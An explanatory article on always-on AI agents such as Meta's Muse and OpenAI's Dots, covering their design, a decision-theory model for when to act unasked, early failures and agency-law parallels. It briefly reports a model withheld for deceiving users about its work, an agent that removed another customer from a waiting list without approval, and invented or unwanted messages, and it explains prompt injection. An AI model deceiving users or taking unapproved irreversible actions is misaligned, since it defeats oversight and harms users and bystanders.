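# Always-On AI Agents: Safety, Privacy and Trust

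## What is an always-on AI agent?

An always-on AI agent is an AI system that keeps running between conversations and can start work without a request. It usually has deep access, meaning standing permission to read or act in several of a person's accounts, such as email, calendar, messages and payments. It keeps notes on what it reads there. When something seems to call for action, the agent proposes or takes a step, whether or not its user is at a screen.

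Enthusiasts were running agents of this kind on their own computers in early 2026. The general public got them that September, when Meta released Muse and OpenAI released Dots. Meta and OpenAI, the providers of these agents, run both the software and the computers it works on. People disagree about whether such products raise concerns that earlier AI tools did not. Much of the disagreement is about what starts the agent, what it can access, what it records, and when it has to stop and ask.

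### One errand, three kinds of tool

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises errands that include getting a refund on a television. Someone buys a TV, and a few weeks later the store sells the same set for $300 less. If the store has a price-match policy, the buyer can claim the difference.

A chatbot can help with the claim, but only by answering messages. A buyer who has already spotted the lower price can paste in the store's policy, ask whether it applies, and get an explanation and perhaps a draft letter. The buyer still has to find the receipt and file the claim.

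An on-request agent can take actions, but it starts only when a person gives it a task and stops when the task ends. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) presented one such agent in July 2025. It had its own computer in the cloud and could use connectors, which are links that let an agent read or act in another service, such as a mailbox. If a user asked an agent like this to check whether a TV they had bought was now cheaper and to claim the difference, it could find the receipt through a connector, open the store's website, have the user log in, fill in the form and ask permission before submitting it. The agent would not check the price unless the user asked, and it would stop once the task was done.

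With an always-on agent, the user does not have to think of requesting a refund when a price drops. In OpenAI's example, the dot notices the price cut, checks the policy, and starts the refund request once the user approves. The user's first involvement is approving or declining the request. This kind of work is proactive, meaning that the agent starts or suggests it without being asked.

An always-on AI agent can choose a task from what it reads. An agent that runs for hours or on a schedule is not always-on if a person named its task in advance. ChatGPT Work, an OpenAI product that came before Dots, can spend hours on a complex assignment, as Keverenge (2026) notes in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, but a person hands over the assignment. Users of the 2025 ChatGPT agent could set a finished task to repeat, such as a metrics report every Monday morning. Isa Fulford, one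 of the people behind ChatGPT agent, said in an interview for Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet* that "right now every agent task is initiated by the user." The workplace software company Notion has sold agents that start on a schedule or a trigger, according to TestingCatalog, a site that tracks unreleased software features, but somebody named those tasks in advance too.

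Even that distinction can be unclear in practice. Muse and Dots both accept broad goals, and if a user has once typed "help me spend less", it is debatable whether the TV refund counts as unasked. Both products also do a lot of ordinary work on request, so one agent may behave in both ways within an hour. Measuring what being always-on adds therefore requires comparing an always-on agent with an on-request agent that has the same model and the same access. Comparing Muse with a plain chatbot would mix up the effect of acting unasked with the effect of being able to open someone's mailbox.

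### The parts of an always-on agent

An always-on agent is built around a language model, the same kind of system that answers questions in a chatbot. Muse uses Muse Spark, which Meta's launch announcement describes as the company's most capable model to date. Dots launched on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A language model runs only when other software sends it text. It returns text, which may include an instruction to open a page or send a message, and then stops. "Always-on" therefore describes the surrounding program, which keeps sending text to the model. By changing that program, a provider can build a chatbot, an on-request agent and an always-on agent from the same model.

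Both companies give each user's agent its own virtual machine to work on, which is a computer made in software that runs in the provider's cloud. The machine has a browser and storage, and it keeps running when the user's phone is off. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* that a dot's owner can open the dot's computer at any time to watch what it is doing, and can also let it work directly on a laptop. Meta stores a user's data and the credentials for connected services on that user's virtual machine, and keeps other people's agents out of it.

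Connectors supply most of what the agent reads. OpenAI's plugins connect to more than 4,000 apps. Meta lets users set permissions for each service, so Muse can be allowed to read someone's email but not send any. Where no connector exists, the agent can use a browser. Muse can open websites and fill out forms, and dots can now sign in to sites through a password manager. Much of what these agents access is ordinary material. *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) lists emails, logins and calendar events.

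Persistent memory is the set of notes that an agent keeps from one session to the next and consults when it acts. Without it, every run would begin from nothing. According to Meta, Muse can act on a detail that a person mentioned only once, and can look up friends' dietary restrictions before it sends out dinner invitations. A new dot begins with whatever ChatGPT's memory already holds about the user, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. As the dinner example suggests, the notes also cover other people. A bystander is a person whose information an agent handles even though that person never agreed to use the agent.

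The agent then needs a trigger to wake it, which an on-request agent either lacks or uses only for tasks its user has already specified. The trigger can be a timer. Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026) relays WIRED's reporting that Muse's internal instructions call for hourly updates to its notes on the people in a user's life. The trigger can also be an event. When someone reports a bug in OpenAI's workplace chat on Slack, dots start investigating right away.

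The last part is the rule that decides when the agent must ask the user. It usually triggers an approval request, which asks the user to allow or refuse an action before it happens. Muse sends one before sensitive actions such as emailing someone or buying something. In Dots, a separate check reviews actions that could affect accounts or share information. Users can add their own rules, and password changes are always left to the user.

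### One working cycle

An early tester of Dots had forgotten to bill a publication for his work. His agent picked up the omission, prepared the invoice, and waited for his approval before sending it. Riley gives only that outline, and OpenAI has not published the log. The parts described above suggest roughly how such a run would go, with some invented details to fill it in:

1. A timer runs out or an event arrives, say an email from the publication's editor about next month's issue. The software calls the model and passes it the standing instructions, the user's goals and some notes from memory.
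2. The agent fetches what is new since the last run: messages, calendar entries, changed files. When nobody has given a dot a task, its connections to the owner's apps are read-only, so at this stage it can look but cannot send or change anything.
3. The model compares the new material with the notes. One note records that the tester delivered an article three weeks ago for an agreed fee. The mailbox holds no invoice to match. The editor's email does not mention payment at all; the task comes out of the gap between the note and the mailbox.
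4. The agent drafts the invoice on its own computer, taking the fee from the old correspondence and the layout from an earlier bill. Nothing has left the machine yet.
5. Sending the invoice would share information with someone else, so the software checks the action against the rules, and the user gets an approval request. He reads the draft and says yes. Had the step been a harmless one, such as saving the draft in a folder, it might have gone ahead without him.
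6. The agent sends the invoice and records the result, including the date and the fact that the user approved. On the next run, the note keeps it from drafting the same invoice again.

Presumably most runs end at the third step because there is nothing to do. Others stop more than once for the user's input. In a demonstration that Keverenge describes, a dot detects that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two deliveries with prices. The user picks one, and the dot pulls up the order details and waits for a second approval before placing the order.

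The user comes in at the fifth step, after the agent has read the mail, chosen the task and framed the question. The sixth step feeds the third, so a wrong note (if, say, the fee was really $600 or the editor had already paid) can keep affecting later runs until somebody corrects it. Much of what the agent reads in the second step comes from strangers, which exposes it to prompt injection. This is text that someone places in an email, web page or file so that an AI reading it obeys the text's author instead of the user. On-request agents face this risk too, and OpenAI warned of it when it launched ChatGPT agent in 2025.

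### From OpenClaw to Dots

The large AI companies described agents that act without being asked well before they sold any. In the same remark about user-initiated tasks, Fulford said that future agents should do things "without you having to even ask". In September 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Pulse, a feature that prepared personalized research each day. Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, told VentureBeat that "most agents still need to be told what to do" and that the breakthrough would come when they did not. Pulse was proactive in a limited sense, since it only produced something to read.

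OpenClaw, the product that made the idea popular, came from outside those companies. It is an open-source agent that people install on their own machines and message through ordinary chat apps, and it spread quickly in early 2026. Gizmodo credits it with getting "everyone worked up" about the always-on assistant and describes OpenAI as having started to fall behind. The same article covers traces of two trial features in the code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Persistent Mode would keep Codex working without an end point, a large change for a tool whose users complained that it quit before finishing. Proactivity would have the agent create follow-up tasks for itself after finishing the first one. Gizmodo cautioned that this is only as useful as the agent's guesses about what should come next. TestingCatalog found signs of another project called Hermes, a platform for always-on agents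 inside ChatGPT. Such leaks show what a company was building, but not whether it meant to release it.

Meta released the first mass-market always-on agent, Muse, in the United States on September 8, 2026. OpenAI presented Dots at its developer conference on September 29 and described them as "always-on agents" that could keep working toward a user's goals around the clock.

OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing dots*, describes its always-on agents as "built to handle everything". According to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*, they launched on GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI had held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, the day before, after researchers raised concerns about its behavior.

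At first, OpenAI offered Dots only to its Pro and Business Premium subscribers. Downes (2026) complained in *OpenAI launches Dots, its Muse competitor* that this in practice meant people paying $100 a month or more. Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK had to wait. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that the agents need a lot of computing power and that a small release would help the company learn how people use them.

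OpenAI released Dots more widely on December 2, adding them to ChatGPT Plus, the $20-a-month plan, at no extra cost. It attributed the change to more efficient models. European and British subscribers got access the same day, after regulatory approvals that took longer than elsewhere. At launch, Dots were off in large organizations' workspaces until an administrator switched them on. According to OpenAI's help page, they are available from November 18 unless an administrator opts out, but Ortiz reports that OpenAI will turn them on by default after a free trial ending January 13.

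### Muse and Dots side by side

The two products have much the same parts, and differ more in who can get them and through which apps.

| | Muse | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Free for most uses; subscriptions for heavier use | Included in paid ChatGPT plans, from $20 a month |
| Countries | United States at launch | Supported ChatGPT regions worldwide, including Europe since December 2 |
| Where users reach it | Its own app, the web and WhatsApp | ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Teams |
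| Connected services | Apps the user chooses, websites through a browser, payment through Stripe's Link | More than 4,000 apps, websites through a browser, the user's laptop with permission, purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet in the US |
| Unasked work | Suggestions based on memory, such as a grocery list from a saved recipe video; regular updates to its notes | Read-only research when it has no task; alerts about a higher bill, a price cut or a scheduling conflict |
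| Asks first | Before sensitive actions such as emails and purchases | Before purchases, and before other actions depending on checks and the user's rules |

Muse can reach a large public more easily than dots can, because it is free to try and sits inside a messaging app that many people already open every day. Meta has also extended it to some users' Instagram direct messages, according to TechRadar's *Meta's Muse just slipped into some Instagram users DMs*. Dots are available to people who already pay for ChatGPT and, increasingly, to employees whose companies pay for it. OpenAI is also testing specialist dots for employers, each with its own credentials and a single job such as processing invoices.

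The row on connected services describes what the providers offer, but other companies can limit how much of it works. Amazon has blocked Muse's attempts to shop on its site, arguing that the agent did not identify itself properly, and TechSpot reports that Amazon is also trying to keep out agents from Google and OpenAI. The row on unasked work rests mostly on examples the providers picked to show their agents at their best. These examples are little help in judging how often an unprompted suggestion is wrong or unwelcome.

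Public figures on use are few, and they measure different things. On September 30, *Meta's Muse* (Donevan, Ermyas and Pfeiffer, 2026), a report for the US broadcaster NPR, put downloads in the millions. A week later, *Meta's Muse AI Profiles Users and Non-Users Hourly* (Cross, 2026) reported 4 million active users in a summary of a TIME magazine investigation. Someone can download an app and stop using it, so the two figures do not show how fast Muse is growing.

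## What do users gain from an agent that acts without being asked?

People ask for help only with tasks they have in mind. A freelancer who has forgotten to bill a client will not ask an AI tool to write the invoice. People also won't ask about a bill that has crept up unnoticed, or about a clash between two events when they have seen only one of the invitations. An always-on agent might help in these cases because it can act without a request, whereas an on-request agent cannot, however capable it is.

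An agent needs a lot of background information to find such tasks. For instance, it can notice a missing invoice only by checking its notes on past jobs against the mailbox. The user could supply that background by hand, but someone listing their recent jobs for an agent would probably remember the invoice while doing so. Arguing for proactive help therefore also means arguing for giving the agent deep access to the user's information.

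In a company, the person who needs to act on a message may never have seen it. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) gives the example of a supplier's email with a new renewal date, which has to reach whoever handles the renewal. That person cannot ask about an email they do not know exists. Reynar writes for a firm that sells workplace automation and so has an interest in making this point, but it seems right.

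Other tasks go undone even though people remember them, because starting them, or explaining them to a helper, takes effort. OpenAI makes this part of its pitch in the Japanese version of its launch post, *dots のご紹介* (2026), which says that ideas and projects people had dropped for lack of time or support start to look feasible. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, makes a broader promise in an August essay quoted in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026). He promises an agent that works around the clock on its user's health, career and finances and will "free up time for the things you enjoy". Ortutay notes that critics derided the essay as fantastical.

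Users can also get results sooner. If a bug report arrives at two in the morning, an agent that starts on it immediately may have found a likely cause by the time an engineer wakes up.

A user could get some of this benefit from an on-request agent by asking it every Friday whether they have forgotten to bill anyone, or by scheduling the question to repeat. Compared with that, an always-on agent adds less. It catches kinds of oversight that the user would not have thought to list, and it catches them between Fridays. Hoeijmakers (2026), in *ChatGPT Dots*, had roughly this doubt at first. He already used AI with access to his documents, correspondence and calendar, and had automated recurring tasks, so he read OpenAI's announcement several times and struggled to see anything new in it. After using a dot in his business for a few days, he thought there was a difference, which he described as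 a move from conversations to responsibilities. With his earlier tools, he had to start each exchange and decide when to return to it. His account is about the closest that early users come to a comparison with the same model and the same access, but it is one person's impression after a few days.

### The makers' examples and the users' accounts

The examples of the forgotten invoice and the Slack bug both come from OpenAI. Its December announcement also describes a dot that watches apartment listings for places within a budget, and one that spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps rearrange the shifts. The announcement presents these as things a dot will do, so they are illustrations rather than reports of actual events.

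Independent testers have also described a few cases. The clearest is in *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026), where Dan Shipper of the technology publication Every recounts that when he rescheduled a flight, his dot warned him that the new time would clash with a meeting request in Slack. He had not read the request, so he could not have asked about it. The dot also filtered his incoming email and Slack messages, which let him sort through them without opening his inbox.

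In TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data*, Lance Ulanoff describes how the agent found an important email he had missed and drafted a reply, which he revised with Muse's help before it was sent. He calls proactivity the product's defining feature, but admits that handing over his data took a significant leap of faith.

Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer was more impressed by Dots than by the other agents he had tried. His dot turned down a radio appearance that conflicted with his schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer and answered a bookkeeper's questions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). It also helped with an insurance broker's form by finding the lease, searching city websites and checking budget documents. An on-request agent with the same access could probably do most of this if Newton asked, so his experience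 is better evidence for the value of deep access than for the value of acting without being asked.

These testers are technology writers with crowded inboxes and a professional interest in new products, and they were reporting on their first days or weeks of use. An agent would presumably find less in the inbox of someone who gets four emails a day.

### When is it worth acting unasked?

An agent that acts unasked is guessing what its user wants, and some guesses will be wrong. In 1999, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research worked out how such a system should decide whether to act. His *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* argued for combining two approaches that divided researchers at the time. Some wanted to build software agents that sensed what a person was doing and stepped in, while others preferred to work on tools that people operate themselves. In a mixed-initiative system,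 either the person or the software can start the next step.

His test case was LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's Outlook email program. Whenever the user opened a message, LookOut used its text to estimate the probability that they would want to schedule something in response. It had been trained on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to a calendar. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment for them to check.

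Start with the choice between acting and doing nothing. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action. There are four possible outcomes, since the user either wants the action or does not, and the agent either takes it or does not. Give each outcome a value, and the expected values are:

Acting = *p* × (value of a wanted action) + (1 − *p*) × (value of an unwanted action)

Doing nothing = *p* × (value of omitting a wanted action) + (1 − *p*) × (value of omitting an unwanted one)

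The agent should act when the first total is larger. Call *B* the benefit of taking a wanted action compared with omitting it, and *C* the cost of taking an unwanted action compared with leaving things alone. Setting the two totals equal and solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p*\* = *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If a wrong action does as much harm as a right one does good, the agent should act whenever *p*, the probability that the action is right, is above 50%. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the threshold rises to 90%.

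Besides acting or doing nothing, the agent can ask first. A needless question usually does less harm than a needless action, but when the user does want the action, asking is usually worse than just doing it because the user has to stop and answer. This typically produces two thresholds for how likely the user is to want the action. The agent should do nothing below the lower threshold, ask between the two, and act above the upper one.

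### A cancelled flight and a clashing meeting

Suppose an airline cancels a user's evening flight and one seat is left on a later one. A user who wants the seat would gain $200 from getting it, by avoiding a hotel bill and a lost morning. If the user would rather take the train, booking the seat wastes $100. A question from the agent takes up $5 worth of the user's attention, and there is a 20% chance that someone else buys the seat before the user replies. Asking a user who wants the seat is therefore worth 80% of $200, minus $5, or $155.

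Suppose the agent finds a meeting invitation that overlaps with another appointment. Declining it correctly saves the user a little trouble, worth, say, $10. Declining a meeting that the user meant to attend could offend a client, a loss of, say, $200. Asking the user first again costs $5, and waiting for the answer loses nothing. All of these figures are invented and measured against doing nothing.

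| | Rebook the flight | Decline the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts, user wanted it | +$200 | +$10 |
| Agent acts, user did not | −$100 | −$200 |
| Agent asks, user wanted it | +$155 | +$5 |
| Agent asks, user did not | −$5 | −$5 |
| Asking beats doing nothing when *p* is above | 3% | 50% |
| Acting beats asking when *p* is above | 68% | 97.5% |

If the agent is 90% sure in both cases, it should book the seat without asking but ask before declining the meeting. Booking without asking has an expected value of $170 (90% of $200, minus 10% of $100), compared with $139 for asking first. Declining the meeting without asking has an expected value of minus $11, compared with $4 for asking first.

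The thresholds depend on how much a mistake would cost. If the new ticket is non-refundable and a mistaken booking costs $600 instead of $100, the agent has to be 93% sure before it books, so at 90% it should ask. If the user can cancel the booking and lose only $10, the agent only has to be more than 10% sure. How easily a user can undo an action may therefore matter more than how confident the agent is.

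A higher interruption cost narrows the range of probabilities in which asking is best. If the user is giving a talk and a question now costs $30, the range for the flight shrinks from 3–68% to 19–50%. For the meeting, asking is no longer worth it at any probability, since even a welcome question costs more than the $10 it saves. At 90%, the agent should leave the invitation alone or, better, hold the question until the talk is over.

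Horvitz treated the timing of offers as a separate problem. He recorded how long several users spent on an email before they opened the scheduling tool, and found that the delay rose with the message's length and then levelled off. LookOut used this to hold back its offers until a person had probably finished reading. He also recommended that an unsure system do less, but do it correctly. When LookOut could not identify which day an email meant, it opened the calendar to the likely week instead of guessing the day. An agent that prepares an invoice but leaves the user to send it follows the same principle.

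Muse and Dots always ask before buying, so they don't use a calculation like this for purchases. If the new seat counts as a purchase, always asking costs the user an expected $31 per cancelled flight in the example, the difference between $170 and $139. In most of OpenAI's own examples, asking for approval is only a small burden. The tester who forgot his invoice gained the whole fee because the agent noticed, and reading a draft took him perhaps half a minute. Investigating a bug changes nothing that would need undoing, so an unneeded investigation wastes only computing time. Most of the benefit in such cases comes from noticing the task, so an agent that asks before every consequential step can still provide nearly all of it. The exceptions are urgent tasks that come up while the user is asleep or on a flight.

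The formula is harder to apply to Muse or Dots than to LookOut. LookOut had one kind of task to recognize, and its users could set the two thresholds themselves. A general agent has to consider thousands of possible tasks, with a different *B* and *C* for each user, and its estimate of *p* may be wrong. How much a question bothers the user also depends on how many came before it. A 3% threshold for asking about a flight permits 97 needless questions out of 100. That is reasonable for a rare emergency but intolerable as a general policy, since people faced with repeated approval requests may stop reading them. Because the calculation begins after the agent has read the mail, it also leaves out whatever the user gives up by granting that access.

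### Early failures

Shipper found the version of Dots he tested before the September launch too buggy to recommend. He often had trouble with permissions and dropped messages, and his dot often could not connect to the browser inside ChatGPT. He and the dot both got confused about whether it should be working on its own computer, in that browser or in a separate conversation. Even so, it became his main way of using ChatGPT, and he expected OpenAI to fix many of the problems within a week or two. His review is fair evidence about the launch version, but it is of little use for judging the one subscribers got in December.

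Missed messages matter more for an agent like this than for a chatbot. Users can see when a chatbot fails to answer, but if an agent stops watching for problems, they get no alerts, just as they would if nothing were wrong. Suppose someone reading their own email catches 90 of every 100 important messages. An agent that catches half of the remaining ten brings the total to 95. But if the person stops reading because they rely on the agent, and it catches only 85, they end up worse off than before. Shipper does not specify whether his dot lost emails or parts of their chat, a difference that would matter to someone who sorts their mail without opening the inbox.

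The agent's account of its work also has to be reliable, because the user did not watch the work being done. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day*, OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had done. The company says GPT-6 Astra, which it chose for Dots, is much better aligned.

Muse has had the opposite problem of sending messages that nobody wanted. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes internal posts in which Meta employees reported hearing from the agent about a childcare request they had not made, career advice they had not sought and orders they had not placed. While one employee was using Muse for fishing weather and tides, it sent him balances for a Capital One and a Charles Schwab account, although he had never shared a bank account with it or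 discussed banking. He feared that the balances belonged to someone else. *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta called the cases isolated incidents. The posts don't show how common such errors are, since they come from employees who happened to report a problem. But these errors are worse than poor guesses about what a user would like. A suggestion based on an invented order is useless, and the user still has to spend time finding out that the order does not exist.

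Another post concerned an accurate and apparently helpful reminder. Muse told a Meta employee to answer a message from her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. She called the reminder "an extreme privacy violation" because she did not recall letting Muse see other apps. A colleague replied that Muse had permission to read notifications by default on Android phones. Shipper, by contrast, was pleased when his dot brought up a Slack message he had not read. Whether people welcome unasked help evidently depends on more than whether it is correct. In Horvitz's terms, the employee may well have wanted to answer her sister but not wanted this agent to remind her.

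### What remains unmeasured

The early accounts do not establish whether an always-on agent saves time overall. If an agent spares its user 20 minutes of chores a week but makes ten suggestions a day that each take 15 seconds to read and dismiss, the suggestions take 17.5 minutes a week. That nearly cancels the gain, even before counting time spent on setup and checking finished work. Small inconveniences also take time. In *OpenAI's Dots*, Voorhees (2026) found himself using his dot more and more, but everything it produced went into one long conversation that he could not search, so he had to scroll back to find things from earlier in the day. He did not find its requests for access to more of his tools annoying, but these came in the first few days, and he might feel differently by the fiftieth request.

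The largest gains are probably rare. One recovered invoice could outweigh months of useless suggestions, and a few days of testing will usually miss such an event. A good study would give two groups of ordinary users the same model and the same access, turn off unprompted actions for one group, and follow both for several months. It would count late bills, missed appointments, hours spent on administration and dismissed suggestions. It would also need an independent check of what the agent overlooked, because users cannot report a missed message they never learned about.

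Such a study would also have to include the cost of computing power. When Voorhees wrote in October, OpenAI was not counting a dot's work against its owner's usage limits, so a fruitless search through the mailbox did not reduce the user's allowance.

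## What would make the risks of always-on agents different in kind?

Many worries about Muse and Dots apply to AI agents in general. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, the cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz says he does not trust either product with his email, bank details or health records because someone might take advantage of the agent, or the agent might go beyond what its user told it to do. Both can also happen with an agent that runs only when somebody gives it a task. To find out what being always-on adds, one has to compare an always-on agent with one that is otherwise identical but runs only when given a task.

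### Removing only the continuous running

The matched comparison is between a dot and an on-request agent with the same model, connectors and permissions, but without the timers and events that wake the dot without a request. Some concerns about the dot will vanish in the on-request version, others will shrink, and the rest will stay the same.

Comparing always-on agents with other agents is fair only if nothing else about them differs. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes an agent as a model, the software around it, the environment it acts in, and the person or institution that delegates the work. Continuous running is part of the surrounding software, as are memory, approval rules and password handling, and changing any of these can alter what the agent does. For example, a coding agent can perform quite differently with the same model when the commands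 available to it are redesigned.

*KnowU-Bench* (2026), a test of phone agents, describes a failure that is impossible for an agent that waits for requests. In an "unwarranted intervention", the agent invents a need and starts a task that it should never have begun. In one case, a text arrives from Bob, who has a new number. The simulated user has no habit of saving contacts that would justify stepping in, so the agent should leave the address book alone. An always-on agent can also keep working after its owner has forgotten about it, which an agent that waits for requests cannot do. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, who fears that agents may end up like space junk, "satellites lobbed into orbit and then forgotten."

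The risk of prompt injection falls when an agent runs less often. An agent that checks email three times a week has fewer opportunities to follow a stranger's hidden instructions than one that checks every half hour, although a single malicious email may be enough to compromise either.

Plain incompetence and much of the privacy concern would remain even if agents acted only on request. In another *KnowU-Bench* case, the agent correctly worked out that its user clears old screenshots on Tuesday afternoons, then failed to delete them in the photo app. It would presumably have failed in the same way if the user had asked. When OpenAI released the on-request ChatGPT agent, Privacy International, which published *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, warned of a "sea change in privacy and security". The group feared that such tools would create new datasets about people,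 share their data on an unprecedented scale and store it beyond their reach.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines such agents by what they retain, not by whether they run continuously. A coding assistant that remembers a project's conventions for weeks is always-on in this sense, even if it never acts unasked. This definition suggests a reasonable objection that the comparison removes the wrong feature, since switching off the timers leaves the agent's notes in place. A researcher could address this by running the comparison twice, first with the timers off and the memory intact, then with the memory also wiped after every task. Any further change in the second run would come from memory, which on-request agents can also have.

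### Does a missing request make the risks new?

When users make a request, they are paying attention, and the request gives them a standard for judging the result. If someone asks for a partial refund on a television and the agent returns the television, the mistake is obvious. Without a request, the agent must first decide whether to act.

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, calls this the activation problem and gives the example of an assistant that notices three things at once: an important computer system at the user's job is in trouble, relatives are texting about something at school, and the user has been sitting still for hours. The trouble at work should come first, unless the texts reveal that a child is on the way to hospital. An assistant that interrupts three times, or leads with the wrong item, has failed even if it detected everything and used its tools correctly.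 An agent that acts only on request never has to decide when to interrupt or what to raise first.

Ding and colleagues also see "a qualitative shift, not a quantitative one", but they attribute it to the information an agent retains. If an agent resets after each task, its designers can assess safety one task at a time, by checking that the instructions are clean and the actions authorized. That check is not enough for an agent that keeps notes and credentials, because the agent can give a months-old summary more weight than fresh evidence, or use a stored password long after the user meant its access to end.

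One reply is that this argument overstates how much requests limit agents. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) described an agent that accomplished what its user had requested by removing another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the agent could not reverse. Vague requests leave even more for the agent to decide. According to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), an agent can be proactive when it weighs whether to carry out an unclear request or ask what the user meant. By that definition, on-request agents already make some of the decisions that are supposed to set always-on agents apart.

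Another reply is that rules can replace the request. *TopoClaw* (2026), which presents an open-source agent system, calls the system's unprompted actions "intrinsically safe" because they go through the same checks as direct commands. That claim is too strong, because checking that the agent may decline meetings does not establish that the user wants to decline a particular one. A direct command does establish this, and an approval request could too if the user reads it properly. The argument for a difference in kind therefore depends heavily on how well people supervise an agent whose tasks they did not choose.

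### A larger dose of familiar risks

Regulators and security agencies mostly treat the risks of agents as an extension of those they already know. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, finds in *Data protection and privacy risks* that many of the issues are similar to those of other AI, though agents could make some worse and introduce others. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by ASD and international partners, notes that agents inherit the weaknesses of language models and that attackers can use existing methods against them. Ashley Zlatinov, who works on public policy at Anthropic, says in IAPP's *Considerations for tackling agentic AI risks* that such capabilities were "somewhat available before, but in a much more targeted way." Zittrain, despite his warning about space junk, also describes a difference of degree in the Berkman Klein Center's *Controlling AI Agents*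 (2024), where he compares agents to dials that people can turn from 0 towards 11.

These sources mostly compare agents with chatbots or other software, not always-on agents with on-request ones, so their support for this view is indirect. The better argument for it is arithmetic. Let *e* be the chance that any one action goes wrong, and *n* the number of actions in a year. If errors are independent of each other:

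Chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

Suppose that one action in 100,000 goes wrong. An on-request agent that takes 5 actions a week takes 260 a year, which gives a 0.3% chance of at least one error that year. An always-on agent that takes 50 actions a day takes 18,250 a year, which raises the chance to 17% even though each action is just as safe.

| Illustrative error rate | 5 actions a week | 50 actions a day |
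|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.6% | 84% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 23% | Almost 100% |

All these numbers are illustrative, since nobody has published reliable error rates for Muse or Dots. Fifty actions a day is at least conceivable. OpenClaw wakes every 30 minutes by default, or 48 times a day, according to *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026), though many of those runs may end without any action.

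The formula can mislead in several ways. Errors tend to cluster, because one wrong note or one redesigned website can spoil a whole series of actions. If errors always came in batches of ten and the total number stayed the same, the chance of a year with any error would fall from 17% to about 2%, but any year with errors would have at least ten. Most errors are also trivial. If one in 100 does serious harm, the chance of a serious error is about 0.2% a year. People or automatic checks will also catch some errors, and if they stop half, the 17% falls to 9%.

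The formula also assumes that *e* is the same for both agents, which is in dispute. If only *n* differs, an always-on agent is riskier in the way that a driver who covers 70 times the distance is riskier, and it also gets more done. But if choosing its own tasks triples the agent's error rate, 17% becomes 42%. Some of the additional errors would be unwarranted interventions, which an on-request agent would not make no matter how much its owner used it.

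Even if the error rate stays the same, a safeguard that works for a few actions can fail for many. If a user takes 30 seconds to check each action, checking 5 actions a week takes two and a half minutes, while checking 350 takes almost three hours. Few people will spend that long, so checking every action becomes impractical. The agencies' advice may have a similar limit. ASIS International's *Agentic AI safety guidance* reports that the agencies recommend handling agents within established security frameworks but also describe "new systemic risks", such as a fault in one component spreading through later steps. Those who think always-on agents only add more of the same risks can answer that users need to check only the few actions that matter, which works if the software can reliably identify them.

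### An old problem of delegated authority

People have long given others standing authority to act for them. An executive's assistant opens the mail and declines invitations, and a trustee may invest someone's money for years without asking about each purchase. Similarly, a phone app that needed a person's contacts once may still have access to them years later. In this respect, an always-on agent is more familiar than one that needs an order every time.

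Economists study such arrangements as principal-agent problems. A principal delegates work to an agent, traditionally a person or a firm, who may have different goals and whose work the principal cannot fully observe. The resulting losses, plus the expense of arranging and monitoring the work, are called agency costs. Kolt, a law professor, combines this theory with the common law of agency, which covers one party acting on another's behalf, and finds four lasting problems that also arise with AI agents.

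The principal usually knows less than the agent. If a dot has gone through its owner's whole mailbox, the owner cannot easily tell whether it reported the right things. The agent's authority is also hard to define, because instructions never cover everything. In Kolt's example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform, without naming the platform or the acceptable methods. By law, human agents are already expected to infer what the principal reasonably wants, and sometimes to ask, so they have long acted without a separate request for each step.

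The third problem is loyalty, and Muse is a current example. Meta plans to take a small fee from transactions, and Expedia has signed up as a partner. In *Your agent, whose interests?*, Azhar (2026) says he prefers to buy flights directly from airlines and wonders what that partnership means for him. This conflict of interest would remain in the matched comparison, because Meta could earn the same fee on a booking that the user requested. But an always-on agent could also suggest the trip itself.

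The last problem Kolt raises is that agents pass work on to others. The common law generally allows this only with the principal's consent, or in an emergency when nobody can reach the principal. Muse already runs subagents in parallel, as Azhar notes, so its user has more to keep track of.

Kolt also explains why the precedent may not help much. An employer can offer a bonus or threaten dismissal, but software does not necessarily respond to money. It often fails through incompetence, which better incentives would not fix, and its speed and scale make it difficult to monitor. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) also finds classic agency-law concerns in AI agents, but it advises against applying that law to them directly and instead uses it to specify harms to avoid. Some old remedies should still work because they don't depend on the agent's motives. Setting a spending limit or revoking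 access can restrain software as well as it restrains a person.

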